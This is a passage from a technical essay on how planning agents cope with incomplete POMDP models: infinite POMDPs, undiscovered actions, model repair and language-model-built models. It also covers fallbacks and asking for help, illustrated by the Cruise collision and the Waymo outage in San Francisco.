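| Tiger | 2 | 2.1 | 4.06 | 0.49 |
| Shuttle | 8 | 2.1 | 10 | 10 |
| Network | 7 | 4.36 | 6,508 | 7,267 |
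| Gridworld | 26 | 7.36 | −13 | −51 |
| Dialog | 51 | 2 | −1,009 | −1,326 |

The smaller models did no worse in four of the five problems, and often did better. With only 200 episodes, an agent has too little data to fill in tables for 51 states, so a crude model with two states can get more reward. Giving the agent many spare states was no substitute for the infinite POMDP. On Gridworld, a model with ten times the true number of states took 59 times as long to train as the infinite POMDP and scored −67.

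These scores are averages, so a rare danger barely affects them. Suppose one round in 1,000 of the original tiger problem has two tigers. Over 1,000 rounds, the agent opens a tiger's door about 30 times because it misheard and about once because there was a second tiger. Each of these rounds consists of a few growls and then a loss of 100. The infinite POMDP treats rewards as observations, so it learns from the losses, but one extra loss among 30 does not justify adding a state. If the second tiger could kill the agent, there would be no later rounds to learn from.

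In tests on 12 problems with between 2 and 896 states, Doshi-Velez and colleagues found that the infinite POMDP matched or beat the version that knew the number of states, though every method struggled with the largest problems. They caution that its states are used for prediction and need not correspond to real situations. They also suspect that the test problems made learning easy, because many ways of behaving would have revealed enough for the agent to learn. An agent that only ever listened in the tiger problem would not learn enough.

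The method also requires the designer to specify the actions, observations and possible reward values in advance, so none of the infinitely many states gives a bark any probability. Doshi-Velez notes that continuous observations and other distributions of rewards would fit the framework. The list of sounds could also be left open, as the list of states is. For example, after 999 sounds, a simple prior of this kind would give a probability of 1/1,000 to a never-heard sound. The first bark would then have a small predictive probability instead of zero, and a later bark would count as the same sound. But this works only if the agent receives barks and growls as different signals, not under the same "left" or "right" label.

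### Actions the agent has yet to discover

The list of actions can also be incomplete. The agent in the tiger problem might not know that it can look through a keyhole. *MDPs with Unawareness* (Halpern, Rong and Saxena, 2010) studies when such an agent can still learn to act almost as well as possible. It uses Markov decision processes (MDPs), in which the agent sees the current state. A missing state causes little trouble there, because the agent can see when it has reached an unfamiliar state. An agent in a POMDP can't see this, so the two tigers remain hidden.

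Their model adds an "explore" action, which leaves the state unchanged but may reveal a new action. A function D(j, t) gives the probability of a discovery on try t, after t − 1 failures, if j actions remain undiscovered. This probability can rise with t, as when someone looking for the power button on a new phone has less and less surface left to search. It can also fall, as when each failure to find a mathematical proof makes success seem less likely.

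If the sum of D(1, t) over all tries is infinite, the agent can learn to act near-optimally. If the sum is finite and no single try is certain to succeed, then in some worlds consistent with everything the agent knows, it can't learn to do so. The table shows three examples in which one useful action is missing.

| Probability of discovery on try t | Chance it is still missing after 10 tries | After 1,000 tries | Sum over all tries |
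|---|---|---|---|
| 1 / (t + 1)² | 54.5% | 50.05% | Finite |
| 1 / (t + 1) | 9.1% | 0.1% | Infinite |
| 0.01 | 90.4% | 0.004% | Infinite |

In the first row, the chance that the action is still missing after t tries is (t + 2) / (2(t + 1)), which stays above one half. However long the agent explores, it has less than an even chance of finding the action, even if it knows that exactly one action is missing and what reward that action would bring.

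If the sum grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of tries, as in the second row, learning takes time polynomial in the size of the problem and the accuracy required. If it grows only like the logarithm of that logarithm, learning can take exponential time. In that case, Halpern and colleagues suggest that engineers should design the missing actions themselves and not wait for a robot to find them.

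They also give a learning algorithm, URMAX, that achieves near-optimal behaviour whenever that is possible, without needing to know how many states or actions there are. It explores in each state until the sum of the discovery probabilities reaches ln(4N/δ), where N is its current estimate of the number of states and δ is the tolerated probability of failure. With one state, δ = 0.05 and a constant discovery probability of 0.01, it stops after 439 tries without a discovery. However, it must be given the discovery probabilities, as the function D, so the designer has to estimate how hard the missing actions are to find without knowing what they are. If D overstates these probabilities, the agent stops exploring too early.

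Discovery can be much faster with help. In *Learning Factored Markov Decision Processes with Unawareness* (2019), Innes and Lascarides describe an agent that learns from its own exploration and from an expert's advice. The agent may begin without some of the variables that matter, and the advice can introduce them. They prove that the agent converges to near-optimal behaviour. In their experiments, it converged faster if it kept what it had learned before each discovery than if it started again. For the agent facing two tigers, one remark from somebody who has looked behind the doors could replace the roughly 11 rounds of growls needed to reach odds of 20 to 1, provided that the expert knows about the second tiger and the agent has a way to turn the remark into a variable.

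### Spare states in active inference

Researchers in active inference call the same problem structure learning. Adding a state means adding a column to the matrix A, which holds the observation probabilities. *An Active Inference Approach to Modeling Structure Learning* (Smith, Schwartenbeck and colleagues, 2020) describes a simulated agent that has spare columns from the beginning. The entries of a spare column start out nearly equal, so its state does not yet represent anything in particular. When the agent observes something that its familiar states explain badly, the spare state explains it better, and the agent then updates that column to fit what it observed.

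In a version of the tiger problem, suppose the designer lists three sounds (a growl from the left, a growl from the right and a bark), and the spare state's column starts with a count of one for each, so each sound has a probability of 1/3. If the familiar states give a bark a probability of 0.001 and the spare state has a prior probability of 1%, a single bark raises the spare state's probability to 77%. The agent then adds 0.77 to the count for barks in the spare column, which raises the probability of a bark in that state from 0.33 to 0.47, so the spare state begins to represent situations in which something barks.

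Using the same spare state to represent two tigers would be harder. Because the spare state reserves a third of its probability for barks, it gives a pair of opposed growls a probability of 1/3 × 1/3 = 0.111, while the familiar states give the pair about 0.1275. Opposed growls are the sign of a second tiger, yet they count slightly against the spare state. If the designer had listed only the two growls, the same pair would have nearly doubled the spare state's odds. The more observations the designer lists, the less probability a spare state with evenly spread probabilities gives to each one.

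An agent with spare states also needs a way to remove unnecessary ones. Bayesian model reduction compares the full model with simpler versions, such as one with two columns merged. For each version, it calculates the model evidence, the probability of all the past data averaged over the possible entries of the tables. Extra columns lower the evidence unless they improve the predictions enough. This discourages the agent from keeping states that the data don't support, but like the infinite POMDP, the method tends to merge a rare danger with an ordinary situation until there is enough data to tell them apart.

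More recent systems grow the model during use. *AXIOM* (Heins, Van de Maele et al., 2025) describes an agent that represents a video game as a set of moving objects. The agent can add a component to its model after a single event, and it periodically simplifies what it has added using Bayesian model reduction. It learned to play a range of simple games within 10,000 steps. Adding a component after one event suits surprises such as an unexpected collision, but with two tigers, no single growl is surprising in that way.

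### Repairing a planning model

Other methods start from a model that a person wrote and search for changes to it. *A Domain-Independent Agent Architecture for Adaptive Operation in Evolving Open Worlds* (Mohan, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2023) describes HYDRA, which uses models in PDDL+, a formal language for specifying what each action requires and changes, and for describing continuous processes such as a ball in flight. Mohan and colleagues argue that standard POMDP methods don't suit a changing world, because the transition and observation functions already fix the probability of every possible outcome.

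A HYDRA agent monitors its observations, the changes of state and its own performance. A shorter paper by some of the same researchers gives the repair step in detail. Piotrowski, Stern and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Operate in Open Worlds by Adapting Planning Models*, have the agent do the following after each episode:

1. Simulate the plan in the current model and compare the expected states with the observed ones.
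2. Add up the differences, giving later ones less weight, to obtain an inconsistency score.
3. If the score exceeds a threshold, try small changes from a list that the designer supplied, such as adding a fixed amount to gravity.
4. Combine changes until the score falls below the threshold, then plan with the repaired model.

They tested the method on balancing a pole on a cart. After episode 7, they changed both the pole's length and either gravity or the cart's mass. The agent took around 20 episodes to regain its best performance, averaged over five trials. Its performance initially dropped less than that of a neural network trained by reinforcement learning, because most of the handwritten model was still correct.

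A person can read and inspect the repairs. Each of the two published examples changes only one quantity, although each test had changed two. One adds 0.3 to the pole's length, and the other adds 1.0 to gravity. The search stops when the model predicts well enough, so a repair may not match the true cause. Similarly, an agent that learns a listening accuracy of 0.5 has accounted for the effects of the second tiger by modeling its own hearing as unreliable.

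In this test, the search could alter seven listed quantities but could not add an eighth. Mohan and colleagues acknowledge that the possible changes to a domain are infinite, and recommend that the designer describe as many relevant aspects as feasible. If their agent for a Minecraft task can't craft the object it needs by its usual means, it looks for what is missing by exploring other rooms, opening safes and chests, and trying to mine unfamiliar objects. The designer wrote these exploratory tasks into the agent beforehand.

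### Language models that write the POMDP

Language models can describe many situations that a designer might forget, so they could help list a POMDP's states and observations. So far, researchers have mostly used them to fill in the tables. In *LLM-Guided Probabilistic Program Induction for POMDP Model Estimation* (Curtis, Tang and colleagues, 2025), a language model writes a short program for each part of a POMDP. It starts from ten human demonstrations and revises the programs after each of the agent's episodes. The agent learns the true hidden states after each episode.

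One of their examples is the tiger problem. The template given to the language model defines the tiger's location as left or right and the observation as a growl from the left, a growl from the right or nothing. The language model can write the correct listening accuracy of 0.85 into its program, but a record of a room with two tigers would not fit the template.

Curtis and colleagues score a program by its coverage, the share of recorded events to which it gives a probability above zero. The language model then repairs programs that leave events out. Coverage would flag a bark if the template could record one, but it would not flag a wrong accuracy, since every growl has a probability above zero whether the accuracy is 0.85 or 0.65. Curtis and colleagues also tried scores based on the distance between distributions, but found them more prone to overfitting and harder for the language model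 to interpret.

The method matched or outperformed the alternatives on all the simulated tasks. One alternative was to ask a language model directly for the next action. When Curtis and colleagues stopped the method from learning from its own episodes, the agent sometimes walked into lava, because no demonstration had shown that lava was deadly. Learning from its own episodes could correct the model, but only after the agent had died in one of them.

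Six and colleagues removed the need to reveal the hidden states. On the lava task, a model that the language model wrote in a single attempt succeeded in 8% of episodes, while the full procedure, which includes revision, succeeded in 83%. In a task with four rooms, the figures were 5% and 80%. During revision, the program looks for situations in which the candidate models predict different results for the same action, and reports these to the language model.

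A gap in the data can remain after all of this. In a task with stacks of blocks, the agent succeeded in 60% of episodes, compared with 100% for the method of Curtis and colleagues, which had access to the hidden states. Six and colleagues traced part of the difference to how the gripper behaves at the end of the row. The demonstrations didn't make this behaviour clear, and the agent's own experience didn't reliably correct mistakes about it. The language model was also inconsistent, returning an exactly correct model of the block task for 36% of 50 identical requests.

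### Hypotheses that a robot can check

A robot may also need objects and effects that nobody has listed. Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Hypothesis-driven Model Expansion under Uncertainty for Open-World Robot Planning*, have a language model propose them and the robot check them. Their system, HUME, starts with a partial map of a home and a list of actions with known effects. When a person gives an instruction, it works like this:

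1. The language model translates the instruction into a logical goal, and the system finds the objects and properties in the goal that the robot's model lacks.
2. The language model proposes hypotheses to fill the gap. A hypothesis can concern the existence of an object, one of its properties or the effect of an action. Each comes with a condition for checking it, such as standing in front of the open fridge.
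3. A planner treats each hypothesis as true, false or unknown. It adds checking actions to the plan and attaches a high cost to relying on anything unchecked.
4. The robot carries out the plan. An object detector or a model that interprets images decides whether each hypothesis is correct.
5. If one is false, the system records this, the language model proposes another and the planner starts again.

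The robot was told to deliver a zero-sugar drink and first assumed there was one in the fridge. It picked up a drink there, discovered that it was not zero-sugar, and then found the right one on the kitchen island. In a separate demonstration, a robot had to set a microwave to 40 seconds without knowing what the buttons did. The system guessed that one button added 10 seconds, observed that it added 5, corrected the model and reached 40 seconds.

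Xiao and colleagues compared three ways of handling the missing knowledge, each with both a symbolic planner and a language model planner. The table shows the share of tasks completed.

| Test | Planner | No hypotheses | Hypotheses taken as facts | Hypotheses checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated blocks and machines with unknown effects | Symbolic | 0% | 42% | 87% |
| | Language model | 28% | 36% | 69% |
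| Simulated homes | Symbolic | 0% | 65% | 82% |
| | Language model | 31% | 49% | 57% |
| Real home | Symbolic | 0% | 27% | 93% |
| | Language model | 27% | 27% | 87% |

Checking a hypothesis instead of taking it as fact made the most difference in the real home, where similar objects could mislead the robot. That test had only 15 trials per method, with three attempts at each of five tasks. The researchers also repeated failed movements until they succeeded and sometimes reset the scene by hand, so the figures measure planning, not the reliability of the whole robot.

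HUME comes closer than the other methods to adding something that its designer never listed, but its hypotheses depend on the instruction. Xiao and colleagues assume that the instruction names every missing kind of object and property. An instruction to find the reward behind one of two doors would lead to hypotheses about where the reward is, but nothing in it would prompt the language model to propose a second tiger.

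The planner is also designed to plan as though each check will succeed and deal with failure afterwards, which is reasonable when a failed check means another trip to the fridge. HUME uses only "true", "false" and "unknown" because, according to Xiao and colleagues, language models don't yet give reliable probabilities for the knowledge they generate. The system therefore can't weigh a 5% chance of a tiger against the value of the reward. If the language model gives no condition for checking a hypothesis, the system treats the hypothesis as true.

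### What is a new state worth?

A planner can't use a new state until that state has rewards. In the methods above, the rewards come from experience, the designer's original goal or a person's instruction. Experience is the most direct source, but a system that relies on it learns that a state is dangerous only after an accident.

The agent has to plan with a guess about any state it has not visited. In the infinite POMDP of Doshi-Velez and colleagues, the expected reward in such a state is the average under the prior, which weights every listed reward value equally. The tiger problem has three reward values, −100, −1 and 10, which average −30.3. The agent expects this reward in an unvisited state whether it listens or opens a door. New states therefore look bad, but once the agent is in one, the guess gives it no reason to prefer listening, the safe action. If only −1 and 10 were listed,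 the average would be 4.5 and every unvisited state would look attractive.

In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011), Peter de Blanc proposed a way to carry an existing goal into a new model. He considers an agent whose goal assigns a value to each state of its old model, and which then replaces that model with a better one. His method looks for two probabilistic translations, one from old states to new states and one back again. It chooses them so that the two models behave as similarly as possible under translation. Taking an action and then translating the result should give nearly the same probabilities as translating first and then taking the action, and the translated states should produce similar observations. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures the mismatch. The value of a new state s' is then the average value of the old states it translates into:

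U_new(s') = Σ ψ(s | s') × U_old(s)

Here ψ(s | s') is the probability that the translation assigns to old state s, and the sum runs over all old states.

With the rewards of the tiger problem, the method works well when the new state resembles an old one. If two tigers are behind the left door, growls come mainly from the left, so the new state translates into "tiger on the left" and the agent correctly opens the right door. If there is a tiger behind each door, growls come equally from both sides. The best match is then an even mixture of the two old states, so opening either door has a value of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−100) = −45, while listening still has a value of −1.

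An agent that was certain of two tigers would therefore listen, which is the right choice, but −45 understates the danger. When the agent has heard two more growls from one side than the other, it should not open a door under the true penalty of −100 once the probability of two tigers passes about 6%, the same threshold as with the catch-all state. With −45, it would open a door at probabilities up to 13%.

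The translation can assign the wrong values because it matches states by how they behave and what the agent observes in them, and neither determines what a person would want. The empty room sounds the same as two tigers, so it translates into the same mixture, and opening a door there is also valued at −45, though the real reward is 10. The translation also can't produce a value outside the range of the values it averages. If the new state were a gas leak in which opening a door had a reward of −10,000, the translation could never value it below −100.

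## What should an agent do once it suspects its model is wrong?

An alarm is useful only if it changes what the agent does next, and the agent can't work out the new action from the model it now distrusts. Suppose the running test raises an alarm in the tiger problem just as the agent has heard two more growls from the left than from the right. If the agent then chooses the action with the highest expected reward, it calculates that reward from the same one-tiger model and opens the right door, as it would have done without the alarm.

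Asking for help runs into the same difficulty if the agent uses the model to decide when to ask. Suppose the agent can give up 5 points to call a keeper, who looks behind both doors and ends the round if neither is safe. At a lead of two, perfect information is worth only 3.3 points under the one-tiger model, so the agent doesn't call, although calling would be better if the probability of two tigers were above about 2%.

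The designer therefore has to choose the response to an alarm in advance, and should compare how each option performs in situations the model leaves out. The table shows the average reward from the moment of the alarm, after the designer adds calling the keeper and leaving the room to the agent's actions.

| Response to the alarm | One tiger | Two tigers | Empty room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the policy and open a door | 6.7 | −100 | 10 |
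| Wait for a lead of five, then open a door | 5.5 | −121 | −11 |
| Call the keeper | 5 | −5 | 5 |
| Leave without opening a door | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Waiting for a larger lead does worst with two tigers because it only delays opening a door. Leaving is safe in all three cases, but it gives up the most reward in ordinary rounds, which matters if most alarms are false.

### A second planner for exceptions

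Svegliato, Wray and colleagues (2019), in *Belief Space Metareasoning for Exception Recovery*, put a second POMDP above the ordinary planner. Its hidden state includes which "exception", if any, is present. An exception is a situation that the ordinary planner can't deal with, and a handler is a separate program for resolving one. The system works like this:

1. It keeps a belief over normal operation and each listed exception.
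2. While the belief favours normal operation, it runs the ordinary planner for a fixed time and then takes back control.
3. If the belief favours an exception, it suspends the ordinary planner and runs the handler for that exception until the handler finishes.
4. If the belief is too uncertain, it can gather information, for example by waiting or edging forward, or it can hand control to a person.
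5. Whichever program has run returns a signal, such as "the obstacle is still blocking", and the upper POMDP updates its belief with it.

The upper POMDP describes each program only by its cost, the signals it returns, and its effects on the state and the exception, so a handler can use a completely different model from the ordinary planner. The division also keeps planning manageable, since a single POMDP for a map with 30 intersections and three kinds of obstacle would have 30 × 40³ states, or about 1.9 million.

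Svegliato and colleagues applied the design to a self-driving car whose ordinary planner assumes an empty road. One handler immediately passes stationary obstacles, such as parked cars. Another cautiously passes obstacles that stop and go, such as garbage trucks, and a third waits when it meets erratic ones, such as animals. In simulation, the car drove a route with three obstacles of each kind and three unrecognised ones that only the human driver could deal with.

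| Available handlers | Obstacles that ended the trip | Time driven autonomously | Transfers to the driver | Total time, in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | – | – | – |
| Human driver only | 0 | 51.4% | 12 | 750 |
| Driver and static handler | 0 | 60.3% | 9 | 700 |
| Driver, static and stop-and-go handlers | 0 | 72.0% | 6 | 650 |
| Driver and all three handlers | 0 | 84.3% | 3 | 600 |

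With no handler, every obstacle would have led to a collision or an endless wait. Handing control to the human driver was enough to prevent all 12 failures, so the automated handlers added speed and independence but did not make the car safer. The human drove for about 30 seconds after each transfer. Svegliato and colleagues also ran the full system in a real car on a road with a parked car, a slow-moving car and an unpredictable pedestrian. They report no measurements from this test, and all three obstacles were of kinds on the car's list.

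### What the human default leaves out

The list of exceptions is fixed, like any other list of states, so the upper POMDP can leave out situations just as the planner below it can. Svegliato and colleagues accept that no model captures every situation, so they make human assistance the default for any exception without a handler. In the simulation, the driver dealt with all three unrecognised obstacles.

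Calling the driver works only if the system can detect that an obstacle is unfamiliar. The car's list of exceptions contains only "no obstacle" and the three known kinds. A fallen power cable lies still, so the belief may settle on "static obstacle". If it does, the handler for static obstacles drives past at once, and the system never calls the driver.

The same can happen in the tiger problem if rain is the only listed exception, because the agent can mistake two tigers for rain and run the wrong handler. A surprise test on the upper model wouldn't help much, because a sequence of 11 growls from the left and 9 from the right is only about one nat more surprising than 20 growls in rain usually are, which is within normal variation.

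Svegliato and colleagues also prove that their car is robust, meaning that every exception that arises has a handler that can resolve it. The proof covers obstacles that the car can detect and identify. It also assumes that stopping always keeps the car safe and that the obstacle eventually moves out of the way.

### Stopping, a simple controller, help or probing

Stopping requires the least knowledge, so it is the usual choice for vehicles, but its safety depends on where the vehicle stops. Engineers use the term "minimal risk condition" for the state that an automated car should reach after a failure. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, points out that the term only means a stable stop intended to reduce the risk of a crash, not necessarily to the lowest possible level.

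A simple controller, such as a program that brakes smoothly and keeps the car in its lane, can take over without using the distrusted belief. Because it is small, engineers can verify it much more thoroughly than a full planner. But the proof holds only under its assumptions. For example, the rule that waits for a lead of five provably opens the tiger's door in fewer than one round in 5,000, but this proof assumes there is exactly one tiger.

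A person can supply knowledge the agent lacks, such as what a fallen cable is. But the agent then depends on a communication link, the person's judgement and how soon the person answers. It also needs something safe to do while it waits.

Probing means trying actions to learn what has changed. *RAPid-Learn* (Goel, Shukla and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that does this in a grid world based on Minecraft. The agent detects a problem when a step in its plan doesn't have the expected effect. For example, after a change to the world, it can extract rubber only from a new kind of tree, and only after placing a tap beside it, so its usual extraction step fails. The agent then explores by trial and error, favouring new objects and actions, until it reaches a state from which the plan can continue. It stores the new behaviour and uses it the next time that step fails.

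Failed attempts do little harm in this grid world, unlike opening the wrong door in the tiger problem. To probe carefully, an agent needs an action that reveals something and does little harm in any situation the designer can think of, such as reading a heat sensor on each door. Edging a car forward doesn't meet this condition, even though it seems safe, because somebody could be lying under the car.

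### The Cruise collision

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise. The taxi hit her, ran over her and stopped. It then pulled over with her trapped underneath.

Pulling over was a fallback. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the software's collision detection subsystem chose between pulling out of traffic and staying put after a crash, to reduce risk and disruption. It based the choice on details such as who was involved, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. It classified this collision as a side impact and chose to pull over.

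Koopman reconstructed the sequence from an investigation that Cruise had commissioned.

| Seconds after impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The taxi hits the pedestrian at 18.6 mph, and the software registers a side impact |
| 1.78 | The taxi comes to a stop |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over, dragging her |
| Within 5 | Remote staff connect to the taxi, which is already moving |
| 5.8 | Wheel slip puts the software into a degraded mode, and the taxi begins to slow |
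| 8.8 | The taxi stops after dragging her about 20 feet |

The taxi stood still for about a twentieth of a second, too briefly for anyone to intervene. It chose its fallback using the same faulty interpretation of the scene that had made a fallback necessary. If the rule had been to stay stopped after any collision with a possible person, the misclassification would not have mattered. A fallback has to be safe in situations the main software misclassifies, because that is when it is most needed.

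Two cruder checks worked better. The taxi had braked because it detected an unclassified object in its lane and treated it as a possible person, whereas Uber's software in Tempe had treated unknown objects as stationary. The wheel-slip check then ended a pull-over that could have continued for up to 100 feet. It responded to abnormal motion without identifying the cause, so it did not need a category for what had happened.

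Cruise and Koopman agree that the taxi misclassified the impact and then pulled over, but they differ on what happened before that. Cruise wrote that the taxi "braked aggressively" and that the pedestrian had landed on the ground in front of it. Koopman found that the taxi slowed by only 0.5 mph before impact and braked hard afterwards, and that the pedestrian was at least partly on its hood before it ran her over. He notes that the published investigation is heavily redacted. Neither account describes the software as a POMDP.

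Cruise estimated that a collision with a similar risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. It recalled the software on all 950 of its driverless systems and changed it so that the taxi would have stayed where it was. Koopman recommends that a car wait briefly for remote assistance after a collision, and not move until it is clear where everyone nearby is, including anyone who might be underneath. He suggests that criticism of earlier Cruise taxis for blocking traffic may have encouraged the company to make its cars move away quickly.

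### Learning when to ask

Waiting for a person every time would slow an agent down and keep its helpers busy, so researchers have studied how an agent can learn when it needs to ask. *Competence-Aware Systems* (Basich, Svegliato and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that chooses a level of autonomy along with each action. It might open a door alone, open it under supervision or leave it to a person. The paper defines the agent's competence in a situation as the best level of autonomy for that situation, given the help available.

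The agent can learn how much autonomy to use from people's responses, such as approving an action, refusing it or taking over. It learns to predict the response to each action at each level of autonomy, and plans with those predictions. It doesn't need to know why somebody refuses. If a person refuses because of black ice that the robot's sensors can't detect, the robot can learn to expect a refusal there without having a state for ice. *Learning to Optimize Autonomy in Competence-Aware Systems* (2020) proves that, under standard conditions for learning, the agent converges on its true competence whatever its initial predictions. The paper also gives a rule for safely trying new levels of autonomy while a person is present.

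These systems plan as though they can see the current state, so they are not POMDPs, but their lists of features can be just as incomplete. Basich, Svegliato and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Competence via Iterative State Space Refinement*, use inconsistent responses to find what is missing. Suppose a person approves half of a robot's requests to open a closed door and refuses the other half, because some doors are too heavy. If the robot's model records only that a door is closed, the responses look random. The robot then does the following:

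1. Find a state and action for which it can't predict any response with enough confidence, after ruling out those with too little data.
2. Take information that its sensors already provide but its model doesn't use, such as the door's size or colour, and select the features most likely to explain the responses.
3. Train a new predictor with each candidate and keep the one that predicts best.
4. Check this feature on separate data and, if it passes, add it to the model's states.

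Basich and colleagues prove that the robot eventually resolves all such states if it has access to every feature the person uses and the person's responses are consistent enough. They tested the method on a simulated robot delivering packages across a campus and on a physical robot. The method adds no work for the person, but it can select only from features that the robot already receives. It also assumes that the person understands the robot's abilities and that the robot's model is accurate wherever the robot may act alone.

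Rare dangers are hard to detect with this method too. Suppose a keeper approves or refuses each attempt to open a door and is right 95% of the time, and the agent looks for a missing feature only if neither response reaches 90%. If one round in 100 has two tigers, the keeper approves about 94% of attempts, so the agent concludes that nothing is missing. The agent would start looking only if about 6% of rounds had two tigers. Below that rate, the approvals may teach the agent to open doors without asking.

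The convergence result also assumes that the human's responses follow a fixed pattern. *Semi-Autonomous Systems with Contextual Competence Awareness* (Mahmud, Basich and Zilberstein, 2023) extends the model to operators whose behaviour shifts during use, and reports the same convergence guarantees, provided the agent has information about the operator's current condition. In an emergency, the operator's condition can change for every agent at once.

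### The San Francisco power outage

On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and left many traffic lights dark. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's driverless taxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm it is safe to go. The taxis crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But requests increased so sharply that answers were late, and the waiting taxis added to the congestion.

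Waymo (2026) reported to the California Public Utilities Commission that 829 of its vehicles drove in the affected area between noon and 11 pm. They had few problems at first, but the requests rose far above normal at about 5 pm, and the company suspended its service at 5:55 pm. It logged 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in which the car met the regulator's definition of being unable to proceed without outside help. In over 96% of them, the car later drove on by itself. Waymo adds that some of these stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion.

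*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) reports that a stopped Waymo taxi delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on the line, mostly on hold. The agency found 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars, compared with six on the previous Saturday. It warns that these records are incomplete and that the effects of the taxis are hard to separate from those of the outage. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, writes that more than 1,500 taxis stalled, but this figure probably counts stops rather than taxis, since Waymo had only 829 vehicles in the area.

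The explanation that confirmation requests caused the delays is Waymo's own. It fits Koopman's comment to Fortune (2025) that the episode looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. None of these accounts describes the software as a POMDP. The taxis also had a rule for dark signals, so a dark signal wasn't an unmodelled state for them. The confirmation system failed because hundreds of taxis met dark signals during the same few hours. Waymo says it set up the requests early in its deployment and that they had worked in smaller outages.

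A calculation with invented numbers shows how quickly such a system can fail. Suppose 800 cars share 10 helpers, and each helper takes 30 seconds to answer a request, so together they can answer 1,200 an hour. If each car asks once per hour of driving, there are at most 800 requests an hour and the waits are short. Now suppose an outage makes each car ask after every 12 minutes of driving. The helpers can't keep up, and each car waits about 28 minutes for an answer. At any moment, about 560 cars are standing still. Avoiding this would take more than 30 helpers.

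Cars that run the same software will tend to have the same trouble with the same event, so the people helping them must be able to handle many requests at once. A company that plans for the average number of requests is assuming that its cars get into difficulty independently. SFCTA reports that Waymo's representatives declined to tell San Francisco's supervisors the ratio of remote operators to taxis. SFMTA wants regulators to require emergency plans that scale with the size of a company's fleet.

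A company can prepare by hiring more remote staff or by applying each of their answers to more cars. Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic signals, and a way to mark a whole region as blacked out. One decision can then replace hundreds of separate confirmations, although a mistake would affect every car in the region. Some problems also require coordination between cars. Stanford CIS, a law school centre for internet research, noted that some of the stopped taxis were blocking others, which is hard to resolve if remote staff treat each car as independent.

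An event that makes cars request help can also prevent them from reaching it. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the outage knocked out cellular networks as well as traffic signals, though Waymo attributes the delays to the backlog of requests. A car that waits for an answer therefore needs a rule for what to do if none comes. Staying put would have been right for the Cruise taxi with a person underneath, but the Waymo taxi that stayed put held up an ambulance. Pulling out of the lane after a set time would have helped the ambulance, but that rule is safe only if the car can first establish that nobody is in front of it or under it.
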